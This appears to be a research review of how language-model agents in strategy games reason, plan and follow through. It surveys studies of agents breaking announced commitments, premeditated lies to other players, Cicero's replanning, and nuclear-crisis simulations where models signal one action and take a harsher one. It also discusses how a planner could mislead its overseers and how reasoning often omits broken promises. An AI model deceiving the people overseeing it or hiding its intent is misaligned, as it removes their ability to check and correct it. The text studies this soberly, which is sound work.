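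The results below are averages for three models, DeepSeek-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, on 100 problems each. Every model solved at least 99% of the problems with every method shown.

| Planner | Failed attempts per problem | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.04 | 4.37 |
| Aggressive, without statistics | 2.80 | 3.79 |
| Aggressive, with statistics | 1.53 | 2.53 |
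| Hybrid, with statistics | 1.05 | 2.87 |

Without statistics, the aggressive planners abandoned nearly three plans per problem and still almost always found the coin. A check of their actions against their first plan would have failed most of these runs, even though giving up a route that runs into a wall is the right decision. The same check would have rated the conservative planners, which planned only a little at a time, as almost perfectly faithful. CivBench plans cover up to ten turns, during which a *Civilization* game can change a great deal, so a low score there is easier to excuse than the same score on plans for the next turn.

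Huang and colleagues recommend conservative planning when a model has no reliable information about what it can't observe, since guessing saved few calls and caused many failures. When it has such information, they recommend aggressive planning if mistakes are easy to undo and conservative planning if they are hard to undo.

In Huang and colleagues' test, mistakes did very little harm because a rejected move left the agent where it was and required one more model call. In a game with an opponent, acting on a wrong guess can lose an army, which favours shorter plans. But if the game keeps running while the model generates a response, every extra call also gives the opponent time to act. A hybrid may be a reasonable compromise in such games, though they did not test any of these methods against an opponent.

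The building also never changed, so a connection the agent had seen once stayed open. In an adversarial game, an opponent can block a road that was clear three turns earlier, so a planner that relies only on what it has seen is safe only if it keeps looking. The models in CivBench often failed to do this.

Reliable information can also make a model keep a plan too long. Huang and colleagues tested a version in which the model writes a formal description of the building and a conventional planning program finds the route. The models treated the statistics almost as facts. With them, Gemini averaged 0.79 contradictions per problem of something it had been told or had seen, up from 0.47 without them. It sometimes put a likely connection back into its description after observing that the connection wasn't there. These statistics were accurate, and the researchers did not test misleading ones.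 In an adversarial game, an opponent that usually attacks from the north has good reason to come from the south, and a model that treats the usual pattern as a fact could keep defending the wrong side.

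## Whether the fault lies in the reasoning or in the acting

A model's decision can go wrong because the model draws the wrong conclusion from its own reasoning, or because it reaches the right conclusion and then does something else. Researchers call the second failure the *knowing-doing gap*. The main studies of this gap test single models that reason and then act, so a misunderstanding between planner and controller can't explain their results.

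### A test with slot machines

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured the gap between reasoning and acting in Gemma 2 27B, a Google model now several generations old. The model had 50 presses to earn as much as it could from a row of coloured buttons, each of which gave random rewards around its own fixed average. It had to choose between pressing the best button so far and trying others that might be better.

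The researchers told the model to use a standard method called upper confidence bound, or UCB, which gives every button a score and presses the one with the highest. In the version that Gemma wrote out, a button with average reward $\bar r$ after $n$ of the $t$ presses so far scores

$$\bar r + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n}}$$

The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the model presses the button more often, and it is infinite for a button the model has never pressed. UCB therefore tries every button once before it repeats any.

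Schmied and colleagues measured "knowing" by checking whether the button with the highest score in the model's written working was the right one. Small arithmetic errors didn't matter if they left the highest-scoring button unchanged. The researchers measured "doing" only by the button the model pressed. A press was optimal if that button had the highest true score, and greedy if it was only the best of the buttons already tried.

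The working was correct in 87% of decisions. The model had correct working and pressed the optimal button in 21% of decisions, and had correct working but pressed the greedy one in 58%. So when it had worked out the right answer, it acted on it only about a quarter of the time. (The paper gives slightly different figures in other places, including 89% for correct working.)

Once the model has tried every button, the greedy button is also the optimal one, and the researchers counted pressing it as optimal. Every press they counted as greedy therefore came while at least one button was still untried, so Gemma's problem was specifically that it tended not to try new buttons. When the researchers had it press every button once at the start, its results came close to those of UCB.

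One printed response shows how this happened. The model had pressed only the blue and green buttons. It scored blue at 1.17, green at 1.47, and all the others at infinity, then wrote that green had the highest score and pressed it. Its action matched its stated conclusion, but its reasoning was wrong because it ranked 1.47 above infinity. Schmied and colleagues didn't score the stated conclusion separately, so it is unclear how many of the greedy presses followed this pattern.

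They then used reinforcement learning to train two smaller versions of Gemma 2, with two and nine billion parameters. The models wrote out their reasoning, chose a button, and received its reward. Both lost less reward after training, and with ten buttons, the share that the two-billion-parameter model tried rose by 12 percentage points. Similar training also improved that model's play at noughts and crosses, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. Its average result rose from 0.15 to 0.75 against a random opponent, and from −0.95 to 0, the score for a draw, against a strong search program.

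The paper concludes that training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but it reports the split between knowing and doing only for the untrained 27-billion-parameter model. The results clearly show that the trained models chose better, but not whether their choices also matched their reasoning more closely.

### What models say and what they do at the poker table

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, scored the stated conclusion separately. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner each played Texas Hold'em against copies of itself. Some prompts required the model to reason first, write its decision on a separate line, such as "DECISION: call", and then give its action in a format the game could read.

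The decision and the action almost always agreed, differing in 0.7% of cases for Haiku, 1.8% for Gemini and 1.4% for DeepSeek. Wang also tried a cruder method, in which a program searched the model's free text for phrases such as "should raise" and treated the last one as the model's decision. That method gave mismatch rates of 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Gemini.

Most of the difference came from the program misreading the text. A player who writes "I could call here, but raising is stronger" has mentioned two actions and chosen one, and a program that looks for set phrases can easily pick the wrong one. The program found no decision in about half of Haiku's responses. Haiku's two figures probably cover different decisions, since their confidence intervals fit samples of about 1,900 and 200. But Gemini's two figures are both consistent with a single run of about 440 decisions, and the gap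 between them is nearly as large. Researchers who infer a model's plan from its prose could easily make the same mistake and attribute it to the model.

The low figures are also less impressive than they look, because the decision line comes just before the action and the model only has to repeat a word it has just written. Writing that line may itself make a model more consistent. DeepSeek's figure excludes the 38% of its responses that had no decision line.

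The step from reasoning to decision was much less reliable. To examine it, Wang had the model fill in four lines before acting: its *equity*, meaning its estimated chance of winning the hand, the *pot odds*, a rule, and its decision. Pot odds are the chance of winning at which a call breaks even:

$$\text{pot odds} = \frac{\text{cost of calling}}{\text{pot} + \text{cost of calling}}$$

For example, calling 10 chips into a pot of 50 requires at least a 10/60, or 0.167, chance of winning. The rule in the prompt was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call.

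In one hand, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, and correctly copied out the rule, which was to raise with any equity above 0.217. It then decided to call, reasoning that its hand had only marginal strength against several opponents, and it did call. Comparing only the decision with the action would not have revealed the error.

Haiku's decisions agreed with the rule, applied to a simulated estimate of equity, 62.1% of the time. Wang sorted the errors with complete working by cause, and did the same for DeepSeek:

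| Cause of the error | Claude Haiku 4.5 (653 errors) | DeepSeek-Reasoner (466 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Equity estimate was far off | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Decision contradicted the stated numbers and rule | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Borderline case | 28.8% | 40.1% |

Haiku misapplied the rule in 218 of these decisions. All but one of those errors (99.5%) were cautious, meaning that Haiku called, checked or folded when the rule required a raise. Few of these decisions were close, since Haiku's equity was on average 0.19 above the threshold for raising. Wang argues that a model that was simply bad at comparing numbers would make errors in both directions. That is slightly too strong, because the rule leaves more room for cautious errors than for rash ones. When a player can check for free, the pot odds are zero and the rule requires a raise with any equity above 0.05. But this asymmetry is unlikely to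 account for a ratio of 217 to 1.

Haiku followed the rule better when Wang told it to apply the rule mechanically, without caveats about the quality of the hand. Misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and agreement with the reference rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. The remaining errors were still overwhelmingly cautious. Supplying the rule without asking the models to show their working made no reliable difference for any of the three.

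Anyone who read Haiku's numbers and its rule would have expected a raise, so its written reasoning was a poor guide to its action, whether or not the call was wise. Ignoring the rule may have been reasonable, because the rule is crude. Few experienced players would raise with a 6% chance of winning just because checking was free, and calling with "marginal strength" against several opponents could be sensible poker.

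Wang and Schmied and colleagues measured different things, so Wang's near-perfect agreement need not conflict with the large gap that Schmied and colleagues found. Schmied and colleagues compared the model's working with its action, skipping the conclusion in between. The same comparison for Haiku's poker decisions would give a gap of at least 11%, about sixteen times the 0.7% gap between decision and action. In both Gemma's printed response and Haiku's hand, the model works out one answer, announces another, and does what it announced. The mismatch therefore arises before the stated strategy in the five-stage chain from reasoning to effect.

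### Beliefs that the model doesn't write down

A model may also have useful information that never appears in its text. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, May 2026) and *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) both looked for such information. The papers share no authors or data, but both study OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with the same method, so a flaw in that method would affect both.

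The method is to train a *probe*, a small separate model that predicts some fact from the language model's hidden states. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes weighted sums of the numbers in a hidden state. If the probe is accurate on cases it wasn't trained on, the information was present in the language model, but this doesn't show that the language model used it.

Sobotka and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B on three kinds of game with hidden information. In the simplest, two players repeatedly choose A or B at the same time, and a table gives the payoffs. The opponent chooses A with a fixed probability, which the model has to infer from past rounds. The others were a simplified poker game and The Chameleon, a word game with a hidden impostor. The researchers used a probe to read each model's belief about the hidden fact just before the model moved, and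 also asked the model directly. For four of the five hidden facts, the probe was more accurate than the model's own answer.

They then tested whether the models made good use of these beliefs. Let $\hat b(a')$ be the probability that the decoded belief gives to the opponent's move $a'$, and let $u(a, a')$ be the model's payoff from playing $a$ against it. The best move given that belief is

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{a'} \hat b(a')\, u(a, a')$$

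In about 95% of the simple games, this move had a higher expected payoff than the model's own play. For Llama, always choosing it would have captured 96.2% of the improvement available to a player who knew the opponent's true strategy. The pattern was the same with the beliefs the models stated when asked.

The 95% overstates the problem, because the researchers compared the best move with the probabilities the model gave both moves. A model that gave the better move a 90% chance would still count as falling short. The payoffs were also random, so in about half of the games the same move is better whatever the opponent does, and choosing it requires no belief about the opponent. In the paper's sample prompt, for example, B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points and A earns only 4.2 or 4.4. A model that plays A there has failed to compare the payoffs, which is a different fault from ignoring what it believes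 about its opponent. Some models also favoured a move just because of its label. Llama, for example, leaned towards whichever move was called A.

A more direct test is to change the belief and see whether the play changes. Sobotka and colleagues shifted the hidden states in the direction the probe associated with a different opponent. In the simple games, this moved the model's choices towards those it would make against such an opponent in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. For gpt-oss-20b in the poker game, the result was no better than chance. Writing the belief into the prompt changed the play much more, though it didn't reliably raise the payoff.

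The models in these tests had to answer with only a move, so they could not reason in writing. Okcu and colleagues studied what such reasoning adds by having gpt-oss-20b walk through a small maze, where it needed to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. There was no opponent, and the model could see the whole map.

They used probes to decode which state the model took itself to be in, including its square and whether it had the key. They also estimated how much the model valued each state, by fitting values that made its actual moves look like attempts to reach better states. If $\hat q$ is the decoded belief about the current state, $g$ is the value of a state and $T(s,a)$ is the state that action $a$ leads to from $s$, then the belief-action gap for a chosen action $a_t$ is

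$$R = \max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat q}\big[g(T(s,a_t))\big]$$

The gap is zero when the model makes the best move by its own estimated beliefs and values. It averaged 0.467 when the researchers forced a move before any reasoning, and 0.268 after reasoning. In states the probes hadn't been trained on, their accuracy at identifying the model's exact square fell from 34.8% before reasoning to 13.1% after. The smaller gap therefore didn't come from a clearer representation of position.

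The size of that drop is uncertain. Okcu and colleagues fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, so the two averages may not be on the same scale. The fitted values also predicted only 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions.

Their evidence on the reasoning itself is stronger. They stopped the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move each time, which showed when it had settled on one. It typically settled about halfway through, so much of the reasoning came after it had in effect decided. When the model also announced a choice in its text, it had nearly always settled earlier, typically by more than 500 tokens (word fragments).

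The written reasoning still strongly influenced the choice. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched whenever it had given its original choice less than a 70% chance. Even when that chance was 95% or more, it switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases. By contrast, pushing the hidden states towards a particular move worked 3.6% of the time, no more often than pushing them in a random direction. Replacing the hidden states for the last dozen tokens of reasoning with those from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases.

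In both papers, words affected play more than the particular changes made to hidden states. This fits Wang's results, where models did what they had just written. In all 1,276 maze decisions tested, the model also made the move it favoured at the end of its reasoning.

Neither paper shows exactly where the information gets lost. In three cases, gpt-oss-20b walked into a wall even though it correctly answered, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. It may have had this information but not used it when choosing its move. When the model changed its preferred move during reasoning, its answers about its surroundings changed from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, only 2.1% of the time, so correcting a mistake about the maze was rarely what changed the move.

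Newer models seem to have a smaller gap, at least in very simple games. Sobotka and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mini would have gained from acting on its own stated belief in only 8.5% of trials with two available moves. The figure rose to 28.1% with three moves, which is still far fewer than most adversarial games offer.

### Knowing what is wrong without knowing what to do

A poor result can also mean that the agent lacked information. Comparing the agent with a player who can see everything can't rule this out, because that player has more information. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) compares language models with a program that receives the same information they do.

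In STOCKTAKE, the model manages stock for an electronics importer over 26 weeks. Six hidden conditions, such as demand, port congestion and the state of a shipping canal, can go wrong without warning, and the weekly reports give only indirect signs of them. The model must explain its thinking with every order, and another language model checks whether the explanation names the actual problem. There is no opponent, and the model's actions don't affect when the disruptions occur.

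The comparison program reads the same reports and updates the probability of each hidden condition with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. It then simulates about 200 possible futures and takes the action that is cheapest on average. A much simpler program ignores all the warning signs and just tops up the stock to a fixed level. If $C$ is the total cost of a run, the model's score is

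$$\text{skill} = \frac{C_{\text{simple}} - C_{\text{model}}}{C_{\text{simple}} - C_{\text{Bayes}}}$$

A score of 0 means the model did no better than the simple program, which ignores the signs, and 1 means it matched the Bayesian program. In one run, the simple program spent \$9,101, the Bayesian program \$6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 \$8,539, which gives Claude a score of 0.26.

Deb and Krishnan ran four models on 50 scenarios each. For scenarios with long disruptions, the last column gives the share of weeks in which the model named a real problem but still ran out of stock.

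| Model | Disruptions identified | Average skill | Ran out despite naming the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 43% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 40% |

The models were about equally good at spotting problems, and usually did so within a week, but their costs differed greatly. Grok and DeepSeek did worse on average than a program that ignored the problems, so failing to notice problems can't explain their results.

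The last column is harder to interpret. All four models ran out of stock more often in the disrupted weeks they diagnosed correctly than in those they missed, probably because severe disruptions are easier to notice. A shortage can also result from an order placed weeks earlier, and a model can avoid shortages by overspending, as Grok and DeepSeek seem to have done.

In one run, Claude correctly reported that the port was congested. By week 22, Claude had been out of stock for two weeks, but it ordered nothing, explaining that it already had 104 units on the way. Those units were held up by the congestion it had reported. In another run, DeepSeek correctly identified a canal closure that lasted only two weeks. It fixed its freight rate for four weeks, paid for air deliveries and ordered 80 more units, although it already had 117 on the way and was selling about 20 a week. Its skill score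 for that run was −1.45.

Deb and Krishnan describe the general problem as knowing but not acting. Claude, however, ordered exactly what its explanation recommended. Its fault was in the reasoning, because it knew that the port was congested but failed to work out what this meant for its deliveries. A game-playing agent could similarly notice an army approaching and still misjudge how many defenders it needs.

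The comparison also isn't completely fair, because the Bayesian program knows the exact probabilities of a disruption starting or ending, while the models got only a description in words. Some of their responses may have been poor because they didn't know how long a disruption was likely to last.

### Why consistent decisions can still abandon a plan

Wang's models carried out more than 98% of the decisions they had just stated, while the models in CivBench failed to carry out more than a quarter of their commitments within twenty turns. These results are compatible because a model following a plan over many turns makes many new decisions, and any of them can depart from the plan. In the bridge game, the planner might plan to wait, then reason afresh on turn 4, write "DECISION: attack", and attack without ever withdrawing the earlier plan. It would then have followed its latest decision but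 broken its commitment to wait.

Actions that contradict the decision just before them are too rare to explain much of the poor follow-through in long games, unless they are far more common there than in poker. If these were the only failures, and they occurred independently at Haiku's poker rate of 0.7%, about 93% of ten-decision plans would survive. If each new decision also had an 11.3% chance of departing from the plan, only 28% would. The 11.3% is how often Haiku misapplied the poker rule, which isn't the same as dropping a plan, so the comparison is only an illustration.

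Wang's study couldn't have detected a failure to keep to a long-term plan. Every hand began with the same number of chips, and the prompt described only the current hand, so the models had no such plan to keep.

Errors in the same direction also do more damage over a long game. Suppose a planner's strategy is to attack whenever the odds favour it, but each turn it finds a reason to wait. Each decision might look prudent on its own, but over thirty turns the agent would play defensively despite its aggressive plan, and an opponent who noticed could expand without much fear of attack.

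A model can also act consistently on an outdated view of its opponent. Sobotka and colleagues compared how much each new observation changed a model's decoded belief with how much it should have changed under Bayes' rule. The two matched well early on, but by the tenth round of the simple games their correlation had fallen to less than half its starting value. In the poker game and The Chameleon, it fell that far in only three turns. The models increasingly under-reacted to new evidence. The decline also occurred, though more slowly, in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason before answering. If an opponent changes its strategy late in a game, the model may therefore still be responding to the old one.

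## Strategies announced in order to mislead other players

An agent that can send messages may announce a strategy to the other players, possibly to mislead them. A stated strategy can therefore have three audiences: the controllers that carry it out, the agent's overseers, and the opponents. The planner can tell each of them something different.

Many games allow players to lie to opponents, and some reward it. An army that always announced its real target would find the defenders waiting there. A gap between an announcement and the play that follows is therefore not a failure in itself, but it becomes a failure of oversight if the overseers get the same false account as the opponents. The bridge game shows the difference:

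| Controllers are told | Overseers are told | Opponent is told | What the units do | What went on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on turn 4 | Attack on turn 4 | We will hold until turn 10 | Attack on turn 4 | The planner bluffed its opponent |
| Attack on turn 4 | Hold until turn 10 | We will hold until turn 10 | Attack on turn 4 | The planner also misled its overseers |
| Hold until turn 10 | Hold until turn 10 | We will hold until turn 10 | Attack on turn 4 | The controllers diverged from the strategy |

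In the last two rows, the overseers read "hold" and then see an attack, so they can tell a dishonest planner from a disobedient controller only by checking what the controllers received. A bluff meant for the opponent can also accidentally mislead overseers who follow the match through its public messages, because they read the same messages as the opponent.

### Cicero and promises that a new plan breaks

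In the board game *Diplomacy*, seven players negotiate and then reveal their moves simultaneously, and no rule makes them keep their promises. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, a Meta agent that negotiated in ordinary language. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than double the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

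In Cicero, planning and reinforcement learning algorithms worked out the strategy, and a language model wrote messages to go with it. In agents like Vox Deorum, by contrast, a language model chooses the strategy and other programs make the moves. Cicero also used its conversations to infer what the other players believed and intended.

An agent built this way can break a promise that matched its plan when it was made. Suppose the agent plays France and plans to leave Germany alone, and its language model sends Germany a message saying so. England then offers to join an attack on Germany. The offer changes the algorithms' prediction of England's moves, and when they recalculate, attacking Germany becomes the better option. France then attacks without having told Germany that its plan changed.

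Whether this is deception depends partly on the definition. If a lie has to be false when the speaker says it, France replanned and did not lie. But an agent that keeps replanning and never corrects its old messages will regularly leave its partners with false beliefs, and its designers could foresee that. Cicero also wrote its messages to advance its plans, so a message could serve a plan without being true. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites Cicero as an example of "troubling propensities toward deception". Settling the question requires knowing the agent's plan when it sent each message, because a promise that was false from the start and one the agent dropped after replanning leave the same record of messages and moves.

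### Announcements that agents planned to break

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, collected such plans from language models by dividing each round of a game into three stages. Each agent first writes a private plan of what it intends to do and what it will announce. The agents then make their announcements in turn, and each can read the earlier ones. Finally, each agent reads all the announcements and privately chooses its real action. Making an announcement carries no penalty, and agents don't have to do what they announced. After each round, the agents see what everyone did and rate how much they trust each other, and these ratings are included in the next round's planning prompt.

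GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 played six standard games this way, in groups of five and for ten rounds at a time. Three of the games offer two actions:

- **Diner's Dilemma.** The diners split the bill equally, and each orders a cheap or an expensive meal.
- **El Farol Bar.** Each agent goes out or stays at home, and the bar is fun only if fewer than half of them go.
- **Volunteer's Dilemma.** Someone has to accept a small cost, or everyone suffers a large one.

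In the other three games, each agent picks a number from 0 to 5. The number is the agent's catch from a shared lake in Tragedy of the Commons, its contribution to a common fund in Public Goods, and its effort in Weakest Link, where the reward depends on the lowest effort any agent chooses.

The Diner's Dilemma shows why an agent might lie. An expensive meal is worth 10 and costs 8, while a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. With five diners, switching from cheap to expensive changes an agent's payoff by

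$$(10 - 5) - \frac{8 - 2}{5} = 3.8$$

whatever the others order. If everyone switches, however, each of them ends up with 2 instead of 3. An agent therefore gains by ordering the expensive meal and persuading the others to order the cheap one.

Comparing the three stages gives four possible patterns for an agent that announces the cheap meal:

| Private plan | Announcement | Action | Kept its announcement? | Followed its private plan? |
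|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Cheap | Cheap | Yes | Yes |
| Expensive | Cheap | Expensive | No | Yes |
| Cheap | Cheap | Expensive | No | No |
| Expensive | Cheap | Cheap | Yes | No |

An agent that plans to order the expensive meal, announces the cheap one and then orders the expensive one has deceived the other diners but followed its strategy. An agent that both planned and announced the cheap meal and then orders the expensive one may have diverged from its strategy, or it may have revised the strategy after reading the other announcements. An agent that planned to lie but then ordered the cheap meal it had announced would look honest to the other diners, even though its order did not match its private plan.

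Shi and colleagues call a broken announcement premeditated if the private plan already differed from it. The premeditation rate is

$$\frac{\text{cases where action} \neq \text{announcement and announcement} \neq \text{plan}}{\text{cases where action} \neq \text{announcement}}$$

When there are only two actions, every case in the numerator is one where the agent did what it had planned, but with six, the agent might take an action it had neither announced nor planned. The researchers say they don't count this as premeditated, although their printed formula would include it.

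How often the models broke their announcements depended heavily on the game:

| Model | Lowest rate of broken announcements | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) |

The paper's abstract describes the same model as ranging from perfect honesty to near-total deviation, but Claude showed the perfect honesty and Llama the near-total deviation.

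The models had usually planned to break their announcements in the cases where they broke them most often. The premeditation rate was above 90% for GPT-5.2 and Llama in the Diner's Dilemma and for Llama in El Farol Bar. The exception was GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where the rate was only 4.5%, although it broke 10% of its announcements in the first round and at least a third by the fifth. The researchers suggest that it learned to leave the volunteering to others. An agent that offers to volunteer and then reads that another agent has also offered can leave the task to that agent, which would be a change of plan rather than a planned lie.

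A broken announcement doesn't always hurt the other players. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama agents playing each other broke 98.4% of their announcements by announcing the expensive meal and ordering the cheap one. They earned 2.99 each, close to the highest payoff that all five players can get at the same time. GPT-5.2 agents broke nearly as many, but they ordered the expensive meal and earned 2.00.

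An agent that announces its strategy honestly has not necessarily become more cooperative. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played at the same table, about 90% of their first-round announcements were false: they announced cheap meals and ordered expensive ones. By the fourth round they announced the expensive meals truthfully. Their average trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5, even though they ordered the same expensive meals throughout.

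Llama did badly at tables with the other models. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. Shi and colleagues think that Llama took the others' announcements as commitments and cooperated in return. But Llama agents playing among themselves also ordered the cheap meal when they were all announcing the expensive one, so Llama may tend to order the cheap meal whatever the others announce.

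### Whether the test produces the premeditation

The prompts in *When Agents Lie* may encourage planned deception. The planning prompt contains separate questions about what the agent will do and what it will announce, which suggests that the answers could differ. The final prompt repeats the agent's private plan and includes a request for its "ACTUAL action". This makes the plan easy to follow, much as Wang's poker models only had to repeat a decision they had just written.

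Four of the five authors later tested this. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 agents gather resources in a simulated settlement, where they could write whatever they liked to each other. No prompt mentioned deception or strategy. Agents with shared goals still deceived each other in 28.65% of their messages, more than agents with competing goals (21.65%) or a mixture (19.31%). Competing agents often stopped talking and hoarded resources instead, so their lower figure doesn't mean they were more open.

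Among competing agents, premeditated rounds outnumbered impulsive ones by about four to one, while the reverse was true among agents with shared goals. In 61% to 93% of the premeditated rounds, the agents planned to withhold information and sent no deceptive message.

Premeditation therefore doesn't seem to come entirely from the prompts. The earlier test did determine the form it took, because every agent had to announce an action, so a planned deception could only show up as a false announcement. The comparison is loose, however, since the model and the game changed along with the prompts. It is also debatable whether silence counts as deceiving a competitor, who has no particular right to know where the food is.

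Some other models actively mislead players instead of staying silent. *Four Bridges* (2026) tested newer models in a game where only one agent knows which room is deadly. Claude Opus 5 proposed the deadly room to another agent in 90% of its runs as the informed player, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 82%. Grok 4.6 more often withheld what it knew (69%), either by saying nothing or by endorsing a plan that put someone in that room. A model's developer was a poor predictor of its honesty, since the share of runs with deception ranged from 6% to 90% among OpenAI's GPT models alone.

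The rules agents receive also affect which lies they tell. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared about 18,700 declarations with subsequent actions in a resource-management game. Agents permitted to lie mainly bluffed more often, or announced one target and struck another. They almost never promised peace and then attacked. An overall rate of broken announcements would hide this difference, which matters to a player deciding whether to believe an offer of peace.

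### Broken promises that the reasoning never mentions

A private plan that records the intention to deceive is useful to an overseer, but models don't always write one. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) tested nine models on one-off versions of the same six games, without a planning stage. The models broke 56.6% of their promises on average, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

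The researchers assigned these promises to the models, working through every combination of announcements and telling the model which one it had supposedly made. Some of the promises were foolish. In one case, three fishermen share a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total. The model has "announced" a catch of two, and the others have announced four each. Keeping the promise would destroy the lake and leave everyone with nothing. Catching one fish would save the lake but still count as breaking the promise.

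It isn't safe to assume that a model willing to break an assigned promise would also break its own, though the researchers argue that it probably would. In Weakest Link, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke half of the promises assigned to it, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement it made for itself in the three-stage version. This comparison is rough because the models and set-ups differ.

The more useful result concerns the models' explanations. GPT-5.1 read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises and scored how far each one showed awareness of the promise. Combining the scores for all nine models gives these totals:

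| What the reasoning contains | Share of broken promises |
|---|---|
| No mention of the promise | 49.6% |
| The promise, but not the fact that the action departs from it | 4.3% |
| The change, in neutral words such as "reconsidering" | 29.8% |
| An explicit description of it as a lie, a betrayal or similar | 4.7% |
| Strategic reasoning, for example that nobody will see the choice | 11.5% |

The models varied widely. GPT-5-mini left out the promise in 83% of these cases and Qwen3-235B in only 19%.

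Shi and colleagues conclude that most of this promise-breaking is unreflective pursuit of payoff rather than deliberate deception. Their evidence is fairly weak, because the prompt asked for only "brief reasoning" and a model could have considered the promise without mentioning it. Some companies also filter the reasoning their models show. In *When Agents Lie*, the prompt asked for the intended action and the announcement side by side, so any difference between them appeared in the plan. An overseer's ability to see a model's intent therefore depends partly on whether the model was asked to write it down.

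A model's explanation can reveal its move even when it ignores the promise. GPT-5-nano, with an assigned promise of one fish, wrote that it could take up to five without collapsing the lake. It took five, which an overseer could have predicted from the reasoning. In a more troubling example, Qwen3-30B had an assigned promise of zero fish, wrote that catching more would violate it, and concluded that zero was the best choice, but its recorded catch was five. The researchers don't explain the mismatch, which looks more like a failure to carry out a decision than a lie.

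### Signals and actions in simulated nuclear crises

Payne studied higher-stakes announcements by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model assesses the situation, predicts the opponent's next action, declares a *signal* of what it intends, and separately chooses its action. The two sides move simultaneously. There are 30 options, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne scores each option between −95 and 1000, but the models see only the descriptions.

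An action counts as matching its signal if the two scores are within 50 points of each other:

| Model | Action matched signal | Action was harsher | Action was milder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

Claude's mild actions matched its signals far more often than its harsh ones did. Actions that scored below 200 matched the signal 84% of the time. Between 200 and 500, only 27% matched, and 70% were harsher than signalled. Above 500, 60% were harsher. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust when little is at stake and exploiting it later.

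Some of this pattern probably comes from the scoring. The options for conventional conflict are so close together that an action can be several steps away from its signal and still count as a match. Most of the nuclear options are at least 75 points apart, so a difference of one step counts as a mismatch. Grouping the turns by action also contributes. A model that has chosen one of the harshest actions can hardly have signalled something much harsher, so when the two don't match, the signal will tend to be milder than the action. These effects would appear even if Claude had no plan to deceive anyone.

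The evidence of Claude's intentions is also weaker than it looks. On turn 40 of one game, Claude signalled that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward (175) and then threatened the opponent's cities (850). Payne quotes Claude's explanation as an open acknowledgement of the strategy. But Claude wrote that it was escalating well above its "predicted opponent action". This compares its move with its forecast of the opponent's move, as the prompt had asked it to do, and not with its own signal.

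It is unclear whether a false signal could mislead the opponent about the current turn. Payne describes signals in one place as a way to communicate within a turn, but according to the detailed procedure, each side learns the other's signal only on the next turn, together with the action. In that case, a false signal could still damage the sender's reputation or confuse the opponent about the sender's intentions, but it couldn't cause a surprise on the turn it was about.

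The chance to send messages can affect play even before anyone reads them. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a simpler game in which two agents repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing. When the agents could also send non-binding public messages, the share of games that ended in war fell from 65% to 42.5%. Nearly all the remaining wars began in the first period, before either agent had seen a message from the other, so most of the reduction must have come from the prospect of communicating rather than from what the agents wrote.

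Payne's results may also depend on how the game was set up. Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the crises, but an essay in War on the Rocks describes a few runs of a similar wargame in which the models found ways to avoid escalating. They used nuclear weapons only after one side was explicitly told to win the dispute. The models in that wargame also described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list, and the essay's authors say they can't tell which difference mattered. Claude broke its signals mostly at the nuclear level, so it might have broken fewer in a game with less escalation.

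### Accidents that look like choices

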